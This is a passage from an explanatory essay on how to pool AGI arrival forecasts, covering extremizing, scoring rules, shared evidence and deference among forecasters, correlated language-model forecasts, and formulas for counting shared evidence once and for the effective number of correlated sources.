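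The right score for a planner depends on the consequences of a mistake. The Brier score barely distinguishes 5% from 0.5%, which is reasonable if a government would make the same preparations at both probabilities. The log score is a better measure if the government would drop its plans at 0.5%.

### Why extremizing stopped helping

Extremizing improved Metaculus forecasts partly because the crowd was too cautious. By the site's own measure, its forecasts were about 22% underconfident before 2020 but only about 4% underconfident from then until the analysis. An extremizing factor large enough to correct the older forecasts can therefore easily make newer ones overconfident.

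Sevilla, who tested the factor of 2.5, also checked whether past data could supply a better one. For each question, the test used the factor that had worked best on the previous 100. Over the last 200 or so questions, the extremized pool scored only very slightly better than the median and the plain geometric mean of odds. Sevilla was still about 70% confident that extremizing would help over the next 100 questions, partly because a factor of 1.5 had improved scores on the most recent 330.

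No real crowd is perfectly calibrated, so some adjustment factor would almost always have improved its past forecasts. Finding that factor after the fact is only weak evidence that it will improve forecasts on the next set of questions.

The right adjustment can also vary from question to question. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* describes a method that can move an average forecast toward or away from the base rate. The method performed well on several public data sets, and it made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. It did so more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

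### Pooling forecasts made by AI

Newer tests pool the forecasts of language models, which can answer far more questions than a panel of people. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions. It compared 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, in 16 groups with more than 1,000 shared questions each.

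Peng and colleagues learned the weights from separate questions instead of setting them equal. With a learned linear pool, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the best single forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups, and came within 5% of its Brier score in the other five. Each group had about 70 such pairs on average, so there were many chances for one of them to do well. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

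In a 2026 study of 15 language models by Douven, learned pooling rules reportedly beat both the individual models and the classical pooling rules. So the linear pool's poor performance on Metaculus may be due in large part to its equal weights. Learning better weights requires many resolved questions, which AGI forecasting lacks.

### The Olympiad warning

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is closer to AGI forecasting. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). They estimated, among other things, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students.

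AI systems reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Averaging the two gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.5%. Extremizing the latter away from 50% by a factor of 1.73, Neyman and Roughgarden's value for large groups, lowers it to 0.5%.

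Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table treats each result as a yes-or-no event and pools the two groups' probabilities with equal weight.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized by 1.73 |
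|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| MMLU result | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 4.0% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 30.6% | 19.4% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Average log score | 1.55 | 2.60 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 3.32 |

Averaging probabilities did least badly of the three pools. The extremized pool did worse than the superforecasters, who were the less accurate of the two groups. This ranking of the pools is the opposite of the Metaculus ranking.

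Four surprises don't refute a pooling rule, since events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen. These four also reflect the same underestimate of AI progress, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. But one such miss can outweigh the gains from extremizing many forecasts of unlikely events. Lowering a pooled forecast from 4.5% to 0.5% improves the log score by 0.041 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 2.2 if it does. Extremizing therefore improves the total log score only if at least 54 such events fail to happen for each one that does. Under the Brier score, the break-even number is about 39.

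A defender of extremizing could also argue that 50% was the wrong baseline. If everyone had started from a 1% chance of gold by mid-2025, then both groups had found evidence that raised their forecasts, and the same factor would have raised the pooled forecast to 13%. But there was no agreed starting point in 2022, and choosing 1% now would mean using the outcome to pick the baseline.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) separate noise, bias and information to analyze how pooling improves geopolitical forecasts. Averaging removes noise well because random errors in different directions cancel. It can't remove a bias that both groups share, and extremizing made that bias worse.

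Across the 38 XPT questions that had resolved, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat a simple forecast of no change, and none that it beat extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

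### Quantities and dates

When forecasters share a bias about a quantity, the choice between averages matters even less. In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The mean, geometric mean and median of the two forecasts all lie between $3.50 and $4.50.

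Forecasts of AI benchmarks have had the same problem more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a late 2025 LEAP survey about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by solving 5 of 15 problems, though a score on so few problems is noisy. The top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, which a median doesn't show.

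Few questions about the date of an AI milestone have resolved. One is Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), about the programming contest for high school students. The median of the 42 forecasters was 28 November 2025, and the middle half of their combined probability ran from March 2025 to December 2026. The question resolved on 3 February 2025, ten months before the median and just before that range. A wider pooled distribution would have given the actual date more probability, but one question can't show which rule is best.

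Larger tests on quantities outside AI have had mixed results, but wider pooled distributions did better in Cooke's expert studies and the COVID-19 projections, where the individual forecasts were overconfident. This is consistent with the Metaculus results, because people can be too cautious about whether an event will happen in the next few months and still give ranges that are too narrow for a quantity years ahead. Forecasting a distribution for AGI's arrival is more like the second task.

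### What carries over to AGI

If favoring recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of pooling rule on Metaculus questions, it probably matters at least as much for AGI, because a 2023 survey predates several years of rapid progress.

The case for extremizing carries over to AGI much less well. The questions that Baron and colleagues used were open for an average of 56 days, so analysts could soon fit an extremizing factor to the results, which isn't possible for AGI. Borrowing the range of factors from the first tournament produces very different forecasts. The geometric mean of odds for the three invented sources gives AGI a 5.4% chance of arriving within two years. Extremizing moves that further from 50%, to 3.5% with a factor of 1.16 and to about 1 in 73,000 with a factor of 3.92.

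The XPT data don't support giving more weight to the people with the best short-term records. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The long-term questions were about catastrophes by 2100, not AGI's arrival, but this is the closest available test of whether short-term accuracy can identify whose long-term forecasts to trust.

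One XPT question is directly about AGI, but its resolution may reveal little about which pooling rule is more accurate. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so the outcome depends partly on how one person applies a disputed term. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.1%, and extremizing that by 1.73 gives about 0.25%. A "yes" would favor the 5% forecast over the 0.25% one by a Bayes factor of 20, but a "no" would favor the 0.25% forecast by a factor of only 1.05, which is almost no evidence.

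## How much evidence do the sources share?

After three months inside Anthropic, METR published an estimate of the company's progress in November 2026, just before Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited the same estimate in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) while explaining a new forecast that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Treating these forecasts as independent counts METR's estimate more than once.

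### Four kinds of dependence

METR's estimate is an example of shared public evidence. Even if the people who used it each thought about it carefully, their agreement adds less evidence than it would if each had made a separate measurement.

Forecasters can also defer to the same person. In a comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), Evan Gaensbauer recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so, and a couple traced the claim to Demis Hassabis. AI did pass the threshold about a year later, but their forecasts may have contained only one person's evidence.

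The same person sometimes appears in several sources. Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors model and also published a personal forecast. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, she also answered the AI Digest survey and placed third for accuracy.

Finally, forecasters can share a mistaken assumption. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 model both assumed that better algorithms would make AI training roughly 30% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the measured rate at about 200%. Correcting this and the other growth rates in Davidson's model moves its AGI date from 2043 to 2030. Averaging the two models would not have removed the error, because both underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

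Cotra had taken the figure mainly from one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. But the mistake was common well beyond the readers of one paper or the users of one method. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 90% interval for algorithmic progress equivalent to 23% to 58% a year, while the experts' interval was 41% to 70%. Compared with either group's forecasts, Cotra's assumption would have looked only somewhat low.

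Disagreement doesn't show that forecasts are independent either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, which is different from widely spread estimates. One forecaster can say 2035 and another 2060, and both can be too late for the same reason. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can calculate how strongly the forecasters' errors are correlated. The evidence for dependence comes instead from what forecasters cite, whom they say they follow, and how their forecasts change.

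### Who follows whom?

Clarke suspected that few people who report AI timelines have formed an independent impression, meaning the forecast they would give without adjusting for others' beliefs. Most would then be reporting all-things-considered forecasts, which already factor in others' views, while listeners treat those forecasts as independent. Everyone's knowledge might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

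Clarke worried that adopting each other's forecasts would make people overconfident. Suppose one person forecasts AGI in 2035 after studying a model, and a friend adopts the date. If the first person later hears 2035 from the friend and takes it as confirmation, both become more confident without having learned anything. Clarke also feared that groups of people who mostly talk to each other would converge on a date for no good reason.

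People may defer without noticing. Another commenter, Emrik, pointed out that when someone gives a date and a technical argument for it, the listener may think the argument persuaded them when it was the speaker's reputation. The arguments people hear are also a biased sample, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to repeat the reasons for expecting it soon.

Clarke then surveyed users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, and 91 responded in October 2022. They named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports that respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers were Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

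Clarke also grouped these people into clusters, because some of them hold views that rest on similar assumptions. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors model formed one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster alone.

The survey partly supports Clarke's suspicion, since a handful of names dominated the answers. But the names were more varied than Clarke had expected, and more people said they relied on their own views. Both findings could be misleading. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to the famous ones, and one reader noted that respondents might not like to admit, even to themselves, having no view of their own. There is also no clear line between studying an argument and deferring to the person who made it.

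Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent even the forums' users. The results are best read as describing one community in 2022, and they can't show how many people shape AGI forecasts today.

Newer evidence is more scattered, but some of it is very specific. Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast for fully automated coding depends on how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed is growing. He tracks the speedup minus one, so a programmer who works twice as fast counts as 1. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that data from Anthropic suggested this figure was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to his co-author Eli Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

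Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2x and the speedup at full automation at 20x. In the simple version of the model, the tracked quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. That takes 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months and 21 months if it is five months. If deference accounts for the whole difference, it added six months to this estimate. A pool that includes both Kokotajlo and Lifland counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

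Other people also helped change Patel's mind. In the essay, Patel credits three months of debates, on and off the podcast, and thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the research and writing. Patel's guests in 2026 included Dario Amodei, Kokotajlo and Christiano. Christiano, one of the most often named people in Clarke's survey, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows AI down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would be a mistake to count Patel's forecast as fully separate from theirs, though none of this proves that Patel copied anyone.

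### The same people in several sources

Several people and organizations contribute to more than one of the forecasts that someone might pool:

| Who | Where they contribute |
|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Biological anchors model, personal forecast, AI Digest survey |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | *AI 2027*, later AI Futures Project forecasts, a personal curve from 2023 |
| Epoch AI staff | Review of timelines, write-up of the AI Digest survey, invitations to join LEAP |
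| AI company staff | LEAP, internal surveys that outside forecasters use, their leaders' public forecasts |
| Successful Metaculus users | Metaculus crowd forecast, Samotsvety |

The overlap matters most when a source is a single person or model. Three of the ten entries in Epoch AI's old review drew on Cotra's work: her model, her own forecast and Karnofsky's forecast. Epoch AI warned that how much readers should update on Cotra's newer forecast depended partly on whether they had already accounted for her new evidence.

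Samotsvety and Metaculus, which together had 63% of the weight among the review's personal judgments, may share some forecasters, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus. This overlap would make little difference. Only eight Samotsvety members gave forecasts, while 314 people had contributed to the Metaculus one, so even if all eight were among them, they would have been less than 3% of that crowd. Both groups were probably also reading the same things, which is a bigger concern.

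The large surveys may also share some respondents. Murphy and colleagues recruited some of LEAP's experts from researchers with papers at leading conferences, a group that ESPAI also surveys. If all 61 computer scientists in LEAP's first three rounds had also answered ESPAI's 2023 round, they would have made up about 2% of its respondents.

LEAP also invited research staff at Epoch AI, technical staff at leading AI companies, and everyone on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI. Some of them may not have taken part, but LEAP's sample clearly isn't isolated from the other sources. Its weighting assumes that 18% of the target population is affiliated with a top AI lab.

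LEAP sent another 172 invitations based on referrals. Referrals can fill a panel with like-minded friends, so LEAP asked each expert to suggest two people they would mostly agree with and two they would mostly disagree with.

LEAP's AGI question depends on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so every answer is partly a forecast of the other panelists' opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take three years to accept it should answer 2038. Panelists can also compare their forecasts with other people's whenever LEAP publishes results, which makes later rounds less independent than the first.

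### A few inputs behind many forecasts

Many AGI forecasters rely on METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the system can complete with a given chance of success. The growth of time horizons was an input to *AI 2027*, and Lifland discussed how to forecast that growth in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at CBMM, a research center at MIT, extends METR's trend to predict that in early 2027 AI will be able to do a full day of intellectual work with a 50% chance of success.

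LEAP asked about time horizons in the same survey as AGI, and told panelists that the best system could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar median forecasts for the end of 2026, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But the groups differed widely on when AI would reach eight hours, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Giving everyone the same measurement therefore didn't make them agree on its longer-term trend. If the measurement is misleading, though, all of these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

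The AI Futures Project has tried to rely less on METR's measurements. Its researchers think time horizons have "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to fully automated coding, so they added the methods based on programmers' speedup and on revenue. However, much of the evidence for the speedup comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the researchers also used Anthropic's revenue growth to choose their revenue assumptions.

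Anthropic therefore influences a pool of AGI forecasts in several ways. Its chief executive makes public forecasts, the AI Futures Project's model uses the company's revenue and its employees' survey answers, and METR's November estimate was about the company's progress. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, several forecasts will be wrong together. The employees may be overestimating, since in April 2026 they put their average speedup at 4x, whereas a METR study of programmers had found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these and other estimates.

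Even the background information in a survey can cause a shared error. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI was assisting with 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the source paper implied about 4.1%. The AI Digest survey gave $4.7 billion as the combined annualized revenue of the leading AI companies, using an August figure for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple in 2025 would have forecast $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second. Both forecasts are well below the actual result, so the outdated figure explains only part of the miss, but everyone who relied on it made the same error.

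Essays and public statements are harder to trace. Kokotajlo treats *AI 2027* as evidence for his newer forecasts by estimating that real progress has been about 75% as fast as in the scenario. LEAP takes some of its questions from the public writings of leading AI figures, so those figures influence what the panel considers, though not necessarily its answers. Murphy and colleagues found that most LEAP experts rejected the short timelines of company leaders, and gave the rapid scenario closest to those leaders' claims an average chance of 23% by 2030.

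The same study found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. The four groups may agree because they follow the same benchmarks and news. Their agreement would be more impressive if each had relied on separate evidence.

### Moving together after public events

Several well-known forecasts moved earlier during 2026:

| Source | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
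|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | 3 to 5 years away (June) | 2 to 3 years away (October) |
| Metaculus, median for general AI | 2033 (February) | 2030 (late in the year) |
| Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (August) | Likely in 2027 (November) |
| Patel, superintelligence | Most of a decade away, or longer | By 2030 (November) |

They had plenty of public evidence to react to. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November when AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, and several other major results. Patel's essay, which appeared in the middle of that month, acknowledges AI's progress in "verifiable domains", such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and argues that AI will make similar progress in AI research.

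However, forecasts don't always move together. 80,000 Hours reports that in the year to February 2026, the Metaculus crowd's 25% and 50% dates for AGI both moved later by two years. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's panelists raised the impact they expected from AI by 2040, by an average of 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters on a ten-point scale. Metaculus and LEAP asked different questions, so their forecasts don't necessarily conflict. Among LEAP's returning participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

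Forecasts can move together without deference, because people who have never heard of each other should all react to the same important news. Suppose three forecasters give AGI by some year a 20%, 50% and 80% chance, and then see a result with a Bayes factor of 3 in favor. If they update separately, they should reach 43%, 75% and 92%. If they then see each other's forecasts, and each moves halfway toward the group's average log odds, they end at 60%, 75% and 86%.

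Separate updating leaves the gaps between forecasts unchanged in log odds, while deference shrinks them. This test can mislead, because the gaps can also shrink without any deference if the news surprises the skeptics more than everyone else and so changes their minds more. Recording each person's forecast before and after they see other people's would give better evidence.

Some forecasters share much of their evidence but still disagree widely about what it implies. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated in late November, after the same mathematics results and METR estimate. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.

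### Consulting the same language models

Forecasters increasingly share another source, because many of them can ask the same few AI models for help. If a model's answers are skewed toward early or late dates, they could push everyone who consults it in the same direction.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether different models make similar errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models are close to a single source.

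That conclusion is too strong, because forecasters who share no evidence can have errors this highly correlated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each see their own clue, which points the right way 70% of the time. Each forecasts 70% or 30%, depending on the clue. Their errors have a correlation of 0.84, because both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

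Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd moved toward the forecasts that the models later gave, but it also moved toward the correct answers. After accounting for that, Spiro found no clear sign of influence from the models (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out influence.

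Another comparison covered people's and models' errors across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors closely resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what would be expected if people were copying the models. Five topics are too few to establish a trend, but the earlier resemblance suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing. A forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may therefore get assumptions that were already common among people.

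Language models can improve people's forecasts even if they also make those forecasts more alike. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people more accurate even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment didn't isolate the reason for the improvement. Greater accuracy also doesn't show whether the participants' remaining errors became more correlated.

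In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models review each other's forecasts on 202 Metaculus questions. When three different models had the same information, reviewing improved their log score by about 4%, but three copies of one model did not improve. This suggests that agreement between copies adds little evidence, and that different models can help each other even without separate information.

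Shared models could plausibly lead human AGI forecasters to converge, but nobody has yet measured whether they do. Spiro estimates that even on ordinary forecasting questions, detecting an influence of the size in the ChatGPT test would take about 500 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, nearly three times as many as the test had.

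## What does double counting do, and how can it be corrected?

Suppose three forecasters each start with a 20% chance of AGI arriving by some year, or odds of 1 to 4. They all see the same benchmark result, which has a Bayes factor of 4 and raises their odds to even. Each then finds a separate private clue with a Bayes factor of 1.5, so each reports odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Someone who had seen the benchmark and all three clues would have odds of 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, or 77%. Someone who has only the three reports could get very different answers:

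| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Multiplying all three updates | 98% |
| Counting the benchmark once | 77% |
| Extremizing from 50% by 1.73 | 67% |
| Averaging probabilities or log odds | 60% |

Each forecaster multiplied their odds by 6, from 0.25 to 1.5. Combining all three updates by multiplication counts the benchmark three times and gives pooled odds of 54, which is 16 times the correct 3.375 (77%). Averaging counts the benchmark once, but it treats the three private clues as if they were one. Extremizing the average by moving it further from 50% recovers some of that lost evidence, though applying the same factor from the original 20% would overshoot, giving 85%.

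### Counting shared evidence once

To get 77% from the reports, an analyst needs one more number: the odds that the forecasters would have given on the shared evidence alone. Call these O, and call source i's reported odds Oᵢ. Dividing Oᵢ by O gives the Bayes factor of that source's private evidence. Starting from O and multiplying by each private Bayes factor gives

pooled odds = O × (O₁/O) × … × (Oₙ/O) = (O₁ × … × Oₙ) / O^(n−1)

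In the example, O is 1, so the pooled odds are 1.5³/1² = 3.375. In log odds, this is the extremizing formula with a factor of n and the shared belief as the baseline. The 98% comes from using the right factor with the outdated baseline of 20%, which predates the benchmark result.

The right baseline is 50% here only because the benchmark moves everyone's forecast to even odds. If its Bayes factor had been 2, the baseline would be 33%.

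The same rule applies to whole arrival distributions, with densities in place of odds. Suppose the public evidence alone supports a lognormal curve with a median of 12 years and a standard deviation of 1.25 in log years, and that the three invented sources differ from it only because of private evidence. Counting the public curve once gives a median of 7.5 years and an 80% interval of 2.8 to 20 years. The ordinary density pool gives an interval of 2.5 to 33 years. Multiplying the three densities over log years without correction gives 4.4 to 19 years, which is too narrow.

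### When to average and when to multiply

Dietrich and List use the same distinction between shared and private evidence to choose a pooling rule. They recommend geometric pooling, which averages log odds, when everyone has the same information, even if they interpret it differently. They recommend multiplicative pooling when each person has private information in addition to what everyone shares.

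One reason is that agreement means different things depending on whether forecasters have the same information. If two experts both say 80%, a rule that always returns the unanimous answer gives 80%, which is appropriate only if they have the same information.

The other reason is that new evidence should change the group's odds by the same factor whether one forecaster updates on it before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards. Dietrich and List call this requirement individualwise Bayesianity. Suppose one of the three forecasters finds another clue, with a Bayes factor of 2, and now reports odds of 3. If that forecaster had shared the clue after pooling, the group would have doubled its odds from 3.375 to 6.75, so pooling the new report should also give 6.75. The geometric mean of odds fails this requirement, because doubling one of three reports multiplies the average by only 1.26.

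Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools meet this requirement. These have the form

P(x) = c × P₀(x) × P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x)

where P₀ is a fixed "calibrating" distribution and c rescales the total to one. To see why, start with a group whose members all think every outcome equally likely, and let P₀ be whatever the rule returns for them. A forecaster who moves from that position to P₁ has in effect received evidence that favors each outcome in proportion to P₁. By the requirement, the pooled distribution must then change by the same proportions, to P₀ × P₁. Repeating the step for every forecaster gives the formula.

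The calibrating distribution P₀ prevents double counting. If nobody has private evidence, everyone reports the same shared belief p, and the pooled forecast should also be p. This requires P₀ to be proportional to 1/p^(n−1), which is the same correction as dividing by O^(n−1).

Without that correction, multiplying forecasters' updates is a bad way to pool shared evidence. Suppose three forecasters have seen only the benchmark and put its Bayes factor at 2, 4 and 8, so they report 33%, 50% and 67%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 50%, a reasonable compromise between three readings of one result. Multiplying their updates gives 94%, because it counts that result three times.

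AGI forecasts fall between the two cases, and some evidence reaches only part of the group. Suppose two of the original three forecasters also read an interview with a Bayes factor of 2, so they report odds of 3 while the third reports 1.5. Dividing only by what all three share gives odds of 13.5, which counts the interview twice. The analyst has to combine the two readers' odds first, dividing by their shared odds of 2, which gives 3 × 3/2 = 4.5. Adding the third forecaster then gives the correct answer, 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75. Dietrich and List note that such cases need a recursive rule like this one, and that correlated private clues are a further problem because their Bayes factors can no longer be multiplied.

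An analyst can't apply the exact rule to AGI forecasts because nobody has a record of what information each forecaster has seen. But the analyst can still use it to understand in which direction the simple rules err.

### Copies crowd out other views

Averaging avoids the falsely confident 98%, because any number of 60% forecasts still average to 60%. But repeated forecasts distort the average by reducing the weight of the others. If five sources say 60% because they all repeat one analysis, and a sixth says 10% for its own reasons, the average is about 52%. Counting the shared analysis once would give 35%.

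| | All six count | The copies count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 52% | 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 49% | 29% |
| Median | 60% | 35% |

More copies would move both averages closer to 60%. The median is already 60%, so although it is usually chosen to resist outliers, it does not protect against a view that many people have copied.

Counting the copies once corrects their weight, but doesn't make 35% the right forecast. If the five sources all rely on an excellent measurement that the people behind the sixth haven't seen, the best forecast is close to 60%. If the measurement is misleading, and those people have seen it and know why, the best forecast is close to 10%. An analyst who knows only that the five sources overlap can conclude that they deserve less than five votes, but can't tell how good their shared analysis is.

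### How many independent sources are ten related ones?

Most sources are only partly independent of each other. A standard measure of their independence is the number of fully independent sources that would be as accurate as the group.

Suppose n sources each estimate a number, with no overall bias and equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If a single source has an error variance of σ², their average has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent sources has a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of sources:

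m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) credits *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) with the formula for how many independent sources a group of correlated sources is worth. By this formula, ten sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
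|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) stresses that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little. At a correlation of 0.6, an eleventh source raises the effective number only from 1.56 to 1.57.

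Correlations that high are common among experts. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast the magazine's advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. The formula uses the correlation between errors, which these figures can overstate, because forecasts that track the truth will agree with each other even if their errors are unrelated.

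In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts' judgments correlate mostly because the cues they use are correlated. If one AGI forecaster follows only one benchmark and a second follows only another, their forecasts will be as strongly correlated as the two benchmarks. Using different data therefore helps less than it seems to. Random noise in the experts' judgments lowers the correlation between them, so a low correlation may only mean that the experts are unreliable.

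The formula assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated, which is plainly false for AGI forecasts but matters little for a plain average. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) shows that the gains from adding professional economic forecasters to an average depend only on their average error size and the average dependence between them. But the assumption obscures how much better weights could help. Suppose nine of ten sources have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the tenth is independent. A plain average is equivalent to 1.3 independent sources. Averaging the nine first, and then averaging the result with the tenth, raises this to 2.1.

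A bigger problem is that nobody can measure ρ from a single unresolved question such as AGI's arrival, and the choice of ρ can determine the answer. In the simple signal model behind extremizing, the effective number of sources is the right factor to apply from the baseline. Suppose ten forecasters have all moved from 20% to 60%:

| Assumed correlation | Factor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
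| 0.3 | 2.7 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 64% |

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise reports that its combined distribution is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources. Analysts could guess ρ directly. In the experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), people's direct guesses of correlations varied less than correlations calculated from their answers to other questions, and experience with the variables helped somewhat. But nobody has experience with errors in forecasting AGI's arrival. The formula is more useful for showing that a tenth similar source adds almost nothing than for producing a number to put into a pool.

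### Why a source can get a negative weight

If an analyst did know the correlations, the most accurate weights could include negative ones. Suppose source A's errors have a standard deviation of 2 years, source B's have one of 4 years, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The weight on B that minimizes the combined error is

(σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) = (4 − 6.4) / (4 + 16 − 12.8) = −1/3

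and A's weight is 4/3. If A forecasts a wait of 10 years and B forecasts 16, the combined forecast is 8 years, earlier than either.

A negative weight for B makes sense because B's errors tend to be larger versions of A's. If A is a year too late, B is on average 1.6 years too late. So when B's forecast is later than A's, both are probably too late, and the best estimate is earlier than both. B's weight is negative whenever the correlation between their errors is higher than σ_A/σ_B, which is 0.5 here.

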